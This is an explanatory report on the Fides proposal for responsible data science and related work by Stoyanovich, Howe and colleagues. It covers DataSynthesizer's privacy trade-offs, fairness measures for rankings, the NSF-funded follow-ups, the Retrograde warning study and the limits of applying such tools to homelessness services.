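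In that article they consider detecting net neutrality violations mainly a problem for network researchers rather than for their own field. Detection requires measurements of internet traffic, which vary with location and with other applications using the same connection. But they do call for research on platform neutrality and on device neutrality, which concerns whether a phone blocks some apps and favours others. They write that it is hard to check whether a service such as Google search or Booking ranks results solely by relevance and openly stated editorial policies.

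Neutrality is therefore mostly a matter for competition law, but it also involves a data-management problem. Whether a dominant company may put its own hotel service first is a legal and political question that no database technique can answer. But a regulator also has to establish how the ranking works. If Google Maps appears at the top, an outsider cannot easily tell whether Google favoured it or it was the most relevant result, much as Datta and colleagues could not tell who had directed the coaching ads at men. Database researchers cannot break up an oligopoly, but they can help audit rankings and move people's data to competing services in a usable form.

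In 2026 the law on neutrality differs between the United States and Europe. The US has had no federal net neutrality rules since January 2025, when an appeals court struck down the most recent ones, but California has its own law. *California accepts big broadband money from Trump* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the state accepted $1.4 billion from a federal broadband programme that forbids such laws, but said it would stand by its own. In the EU, the Digital Markets Act prohibits the largest platforms from ranking their own services more favourably than those of others. Of the fine announced in *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (European Commission, 2026), €460 million was for breaking this rule in Google Search. The decision, *Case DMA.100193* (European Commission, 2026), covers Google's shopping, flight, train, hotel, map, translation,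 sports and gaming services, and orders the company to stop favouring them.

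## The Fides platform: the proposal, what was built and how it has fared

Fides, whose name is Latin for "trust", was a proposal to build checks for fairness, accountability and transparency into software for sharing, combining and analysing data. Stoyanovich and her five co-authors wanted these checks to apply while analysts were still preparing the data, before an auditor or regulator examined the results.

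### The case for a shared platform

According to the abstract of *Fides*, most work on responsible data analysis had come from researchers in data mining, machine learning, security and privacy, who concentrated on the fairness, accountability and transparency (FAT) of specific algorithms and their outputs. *Fides* argues that all three properties can fail earlier in the analysis. Unnoticed bias can make an analysis unfair, hidden assumptions can make it less transparent, and spurious correlations can reduce accountability by leading to results that other people cannot reproduce.

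Suppose a city records 100 facts about each person who enters a shelter, and none of them affects who later finds stable housing. An analyst tests each fact separately and accepts any link that would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. About five of the 100 will pass anyway, and if the tests are independent, there is a 99% chance that at least one will. The analyst reports that people born in March do better, but another city that repeats the test finds no such link. If a platform had recorded all 100 tests, a reviewer could have asked for a threshold of 0.05%, which would have cut the chance of any false finding to about 5%.

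"Fides: Towards a Platform for Responsible Data Science" extends the problem beyond decisions about people. Climate studies need data from geographically diverse regions, and supply-chain analyses need data that covers the full range of products and customers. The paper adds that non-experts increasingly apply machine learning, which raises the potential for misuse. It concludes that analysts need a shared platform with features to "encourage (and in some cases, enforce)" good practice at every stage. In the report on the April 2016 workshop, Abiteboul and colleagues had already asked for a tool that would support analysts from the selection of data onward and check whether that selection was fair.

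These premises would also support a separate tool for each stage, so the case for a single platform depends on a further claim, that the cause of a problem often lies at a different stage from its symptoms. In the homelessness examples, an analyst who sees too few women in the results needs to know what an earlier query left out. According to the abstract of a talk by Stoyanovich at Princeton CITP, a centre for technology policy, it is "insufficient, and often impossible" to find and reduce bias by examining the analysis phase alone. Howe (2018), in *FAT Databases*, drew a diagram that put most FAT problems in the choice and preparation of data and most FAT research in machine learning applications, but he gave no counts for either.

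### Following a dataset through the design

A diagram in the June 2017 talk on *Fides* divides the platform into sharing and curation, integration, and processing. Provenance, explanations, and verification and compliance support all three.

Under sharing and curation, staff at a shelter contributing records to the homelessness project would annotate them, noting for example that clients could decline questions about health and that minors are missing, and would then anonymise them. Under integration, analysts would decide which providers' datasets to use (triage), work out that "RRH" in one and "rapid rehousing" in another mean the same service (alignment), and convert everything to one format (transformation). Processing covers the querying, ranking and analysis that lead to a recommendation.

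The main benefit would come from carrying information between these stages. The platform could, for example, trace a shortage of women back to the filter that caused it. The shelter's note about missing minors would accompany the final results. A compliance check could confirm that the analyst had used the records only as the shelter had agreed.

The diagram does not show how software would do any of this, or which checks would block an analyst and which would only give a warning. Permissions are probably the easiest to enforce, because a data owner can state them exactly. A fairness rule is harder to enforce automatically, because the filter that leaves out most of the women may still suit the programme's purpose, and blocking it would then be a mistake.

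### DataSynthesizer and the cost of privacy

The team presented its first new tool, DataSynthesizer, at the same conference as the Fides paper. The tool addresses the sharing stage, where legal agreements are a major obstacle. Ping, Stoyanovich and Howe report in *DataSynthesizer* that their colleagues typically needed 18 months to set one up. Data scientists often cannot tell whether they can help until they see the data, so many projects fail before they start. DataSynthesizer produces an artificial dataset that resembles the real one, so outsiders can begin work while lawyers negotiate the agreement.

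The software first summarises the real data, then draws artificial records from the summary, and finally lets the owner compare the two datasets. It has three modes:

- Random mode generates values of the right type, such as whole numbers for age, and preserves no other pattern. It is for extremely sensitive data.
- Independent attribute mode copies how common each value is, one column at a time, but ignores links between columns.
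- Correlated attribute mode also learns which columns depend on which, using a Bayesian network, a diagram of dependencies with probabilities attached. Income might depend on age and education, for instance. By default, each column can depend on up to four others.

The last two modes use differential privacy. If D and D′ are datasets that differ in one person's record, a procedure A must satisfy, for every possible output O,

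Pr(A(D) = O) ≤ e^ε × Pr(A(D′) = O).

A smaller ε gives more privacy. DataSynthesizer sets it to 0.1 by default, so one person's record can change the probability of any output by a factor of at most about 1.1. The software achieves this by adding random noise to the frequencies in its summary.

In independent mode, the average size of this noise is 1/(nε), where n is the number of people. For 1,000 people that is one percentage point, which hardly matters for a group that makes up half the data. But a group of five people makes up only 0.5%, and the noise has about a 30% chance of pushing that figure below zero. When that happens, the software resets the figure to zero and the group disappears from the artificial data. Protecting privacy therefore distorts the data most for small groups, the ones whose absence worried Stoyanovich and her colleagues.

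Correlated mode needs far more data. With d columns and up to k dependencies for each, the average noise is 4(d − k)/(nε). For 1,000 people, 14 columns and the default settings, this is 40 percentage points, enough to hide most real patterns. Ping and colleagues recommend independent mode when there is too little data, but that mode would conceal the problem in Stoyanovich's query example. If women make up 40% of the real data but only 10% of people unsheltered for over two months, the artificial data will show about 40% in both cases, because the software discards the link between sex and time without shelter.

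The privacy guarantee also has a gap, because the software adds noise to frequencies but takes each column's range directly from the real data. If one client is 97 and everyone else is under 70, the upper limit for age could reveal that client's presence.

Howe described a related technique for altering data before release. To stop race from influencing hiring, for example, the data's owner could edit or reweight the records until race and grades are statistically independent. He then applied the technique to bicycle-sharing companies in Seattle, which have to publish trip data but might want to hide a marketing campaign aimed at women, and could do so by removing the link between company and gender. An employer could erase evidence of discrimination that an auditor needs in the same way.

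### Fairness in rankings

Statistical parity assumes that each person either gets a good outcome or does not. In a ranking, everyone gets a position, and a high one is worth more than a low one. Ke Yang and Stoyanovich therefore proposed measures that compare a protected group's share at several cut-off points, such as the top 10 and top 20, with its share of the whole list. These measures use a logarithmic discount to give less weight to cut-offs further down (Stoyanovich 2019, *TransFAT*).

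Suppose 10 of 20 job applicants are women but only two are in the top 10. Women's share there is 20%, compared with 50% overall, a gap of 0.3. Multiplying by the discount for position 10, 1/log₂(10) or about 0.3, gives 0.09. The gap at position 20 is zero because the top 20 includes everyone, so the total is 0.09. The worst possible total, with no women in the top 10, is 0.15, so this ranking scores 0.09/0.15, or 0.6, on a scale from 0 (proportional) to 1. The score would be the same whether the two women came first and second or ninth and tenth. The measure also handles only two groups at a time.

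Other work dealt with hiring when candidates arrive one by one and the employer has to accept or reject each on the spot. The standard strategy is to reject an initial batch, note the best scores in it, and then accept later candidates who beat them. Stoyanovich reports that if one group tends to score lower, for instance because of historical disadvantage, the algorithm should set a separate standard for each group. With a common standard, the algorithm can still meet its diversity quota but may pick weaker members of the disadvantaged group, probably because few of them meet the standard and the remaining places have to go to whoever arrives late.

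The team combined several of these ideas in Ranking Facts, a web application that produces a "nutritional label" for a ranking. A Recipe panel lists the attributes and weights that the ranking's designer chose, while an Ingredients panel lists the attributes most closely associated with a high position, which may differ from those in the Recipe. Other panels cover fairness, diversity and stability (whether small changes to the data or weights would reorder the list).

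### Grants, a second FIDES and the missing platform

In September 2017 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) began funding a four-year project called "Foundations of Responsible Data Management". According to the University of Washington's *Responsible Data Science*, the grant was worth $1.6 million. Stoyanovich led the project with Howe, Miklau and H. V. Jagadish of the University of Michigan. In her slides, she put the project's name beside the Fides diagram. According to the project's public description, it would develop techniques and practices for the early stages of the data lifecycle, but the description does not mention building a platform.

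In *Follow the data!*, a talk from about 2018, Stoyanovich showed the diagram several times and presented individual tools in between. One of them, WebdamLog, was an access-control system older than Fides. Its users state who may read their data, and the system determines who may read anything derived from it. For example, if Sue makes an album from Pete's photos, Pete's restrictions still apply. This is the closest the team came to the Fides idea of carrying properties from one stage to the next, though WebdamLog carries permissions rather than fairness properties. The table matches the tools from this period to the parts of the design they fit best.

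| Part of the design | Functions | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing and curation | annotation, anonymisation | DataSynthesizer |
| Integration | triage, alignment, transformation | none |
| Processing | querying, ranking, analytics | diverse selection, fairness measures for rankings |
| Across all stages | provenance, explanations, verification and compliance | WebdamLog, Ranking Facts |

The gap at integration matters because merging data from many providers was central to the homelessness example. *FairPrep*, the 2019 testing framework, did not fill it either, since it handled cleaning and model selection but left integration and curation for later.

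An integrated platform seems never to have appeared. The abstract for the Princeton CITP talk describes Fides in the present tense, as an open-source platform that "checks and maintains FAT properties", but also calls it ongoing work. When Stoyanovich summarised the project's results in *TransFAT* in June 2019, she described separate tools and did not mention Fides in the text. That November, Schelter, Stoyanovich and their co-authors wrote in *FairPrep* that very little had been done to give data scientists system-level support.

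In 2019 the NSF awarded $2 million to a project that gave the name a new meaning, the Framework for Integrative Data Equity Systems (FIDES). Its lead investigators included Howe, Stoyanovich and three researchers from Michigan, among them Jagadish. *Framework for Integrative Data Equity Systems*, a page by Michigan's data science institute, MIDAS, describes a national institute for research on sensitive data. The investigators planned to develop nutritional labels for data and models, and methods for reducing privacy and bias risks when combining datasets. Their example label, for a ranking of American computer science departments, shows that the ranking is stable but may be unfair to small departments. They held their first workshop by video in March 2020. The page mentions a "novel data analytics infrastructure", but again as something the project would lead to.

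In 2026 other researchers were still proposing a system of this kind. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *RAIDS*, call existing tools for provenance, fairness and documentation "disconnected fragments". In their proposed system, every operation would return its output with a record of the evidence behind it, the limits it satisfies and the actions it permits. The system could then repair the data, request human review or stop. This would go further towards enforcement than the Fides diagram, but *RAIDS* is also a vision paper.

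### Whether this is the database field's job

Some database researchers might reasonably have seen all this as a distraction, and Stoyanovich and her colleagues put that objection to the field at two conferences in 2018. In *A Technical Research Agenda in Data Ethics and Responsible Data Management*, written for a June session at SIGMOD in Houston, Stoyanovich, Howe and Jagadish (2018) asked whether the subject would "dilute our core competency". In August they joined Miklau for a panel at VLDB, another major database conference, in Rio de Janeiro. In the panel's description, *A Debate on Data and Algorithmic Ethics*, Stoyanovich, Howe and colleagues (2018) also asked whether fairness and transparency are "soft topics" better left to policy. The organisers assigned the debaters their positions in advance and planned for the audience to vote on the winners.

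Their main reply was that the database field "owns" the systems that produce the input to machine learning. Howe developed this point at SIGMOD, arguing that databases traditionally have to return exact answers, but people increasingly use query results to train models, so what matters is whether the trained model works on new cases. A database then becomes a "training set management system". A training set can be bad because it is too small, leaks private information, has unknown origins or reinforces discrimination. Database researchers already work on several of these problems.

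Stoyanovich summed up the argument in a slogan, which Abiteboul (2018) quotes in *Issues in Ethical Data Management* as "Ethics is the new ACID". She ended her own SIGMOD slides with "FAT is the new ACID". ACID stands for four guarantees that databases offer for transactions such as a bank transfer. Atomicity means the money leaves one account and reaches the other, or neither happens. Consistency means the transfer leaves the database obeying its rules, for example that no balance is negative. Isolation means simultaneous transfers do not interfere with one another, and durability means a completed transfer survives a crash. Because the database provides these guarantees, programmers do not have to build them into every application.

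The comparison works well for provenance and differential privacy, which a system can provide without knowing what the data is for, but less well for fairness. A database can guarantee atomicity in the same way for a bank and a hospital, but people have to choose a fairness criterion for each kind of decision.

Database researchers have since largely accepted work on responsible systems as part of their job. *The Cambridge Report on Database Research* (2025) calls them "perhaps a natural choice to lead" it. The remaining gaps it lists include ways to judge data quality for a specific task and provenance that follows data through its whole lifecycle, both of which Fides would have needed.

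### Whether warnings change what analysts do

A platform that encourages good practice is useful only if analysts respond to it. In 2024, Galen Harrison and colleagues tested whether they do, using Retrograde, an extension for JupyterLab, where data scientists write and run code in notebooks. Retrograde tracks data through the code and warns about protected traits, possible proxies for those traits, missing values and differences in a model's performance across groups.

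In the experiment, 51 data scientists built models to decide on loans. One group received warnings throughout, another received them only at the end, and a third received none. The warnings led participants to deal with missing data, avoid using protected traits as predictors and reduce differences in model performance between demographic groups. They also made participants more sceptical of their own models.

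This is encouraging evidence for the milder half of the Fides proposal, because the analysts changed their work voluntarily. But the groups averaged only about 17 people, who worked on an experimental task with no real borrowers. Warnings might lose their effect once analysts have seen hundreds of them or face a deadline. Retrograde also monitors only one analyst's notebook, so it could not have warned anyone that a shelter had withheld its records on minors.

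### Whether homelessness services suit the approach

Canadian research from 2025 suggests that the main Fides example was harder than the diagram implied. *The Datafication of Care in Public Homelessness Services* (2025) is an ethnographic study of how Toronto's homelessness system uses data. The city had standardised its procedures, but frontline workers also relied on rules of thumb to cope with uncertainty, scarce resources and clients who did not want to share information. In *Understanding Data Usage when Making High-Stakes Frontline Decisions in Homelessness Services*, Masrani, Messier and colleagues (2025) found that shelter staff, who face trauma, compassion fatigue and burnout, were reluctant to hand decisions about vulnerable people over to data systems.

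These findings show limits to what better data management can achieve. An analyst could learn from annotations that many clients had declined to answer a question, but not what their answers would have been. Even a fair ranking does not increase the supply of housing. And if workers often depart from the recommendations, an audit of the data and the algorithm will miss part of how people get housing.

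These services still need data tools. Many American communities have ranked homeless people for housing with a survey called the VI-SPDAT. It involves no machine learning, but Stoyanovich argues that nobody can interpret its scores without knowing how the answers were collected. Sharing data can also help without any algorithm making recommendations. PolicyWise's *Building the foundations for responsible data sharing for youth homelessness services* describes a pilot between two Calgary agencies. When services are not connected, young people have to repeat their story, staff duplicate assessments and referrals take longer. The pilot addressed the sharing stage, where Stoyanovich had located the problem of the missing minors.

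### What the authors kept in 2022

Stoyanovich, Abiteboul and Howe restated the argument with Jagadish and Schelter in *Responsible Data Management*, published in *Communications of the ACM* in 2022. They still held that choices made while collecting and preparing data strongly affect whether a system is fair, and still criticised researchers for concentrating on the "last mile" of analysis. But their main example was now hiring, and they paid more attention to what happens after an organisation starts using a system. An earlier paper with the same title had already shifted the focus to automated decision systems, which Stoyanovich and colleagues define as combining human and automated decisions.

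The 2022 article also describes mlinspect, a software library that does part of what Fides was meant to do. It reads an analyst's existing data-preparation code, reconstructs the sequence of operations and reports where a group's share of the data changes sharply. It could have flagged the filter that removed most of the women from the homelessness data. Unlike Fides, it does not require organisations to move their work to a shared platform, which probably makes it easier to adopt, but it cannot detect what happened to the data before it reached the analyst.

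The authors had also become more cautious about automation. In 2017 they wanted a platform that would sometimes enforce good practice, but in 2022 they wrote that nobody can fully automate responsibility, because a person always remains accountable for a system's decisions, even if software does some of the checks.
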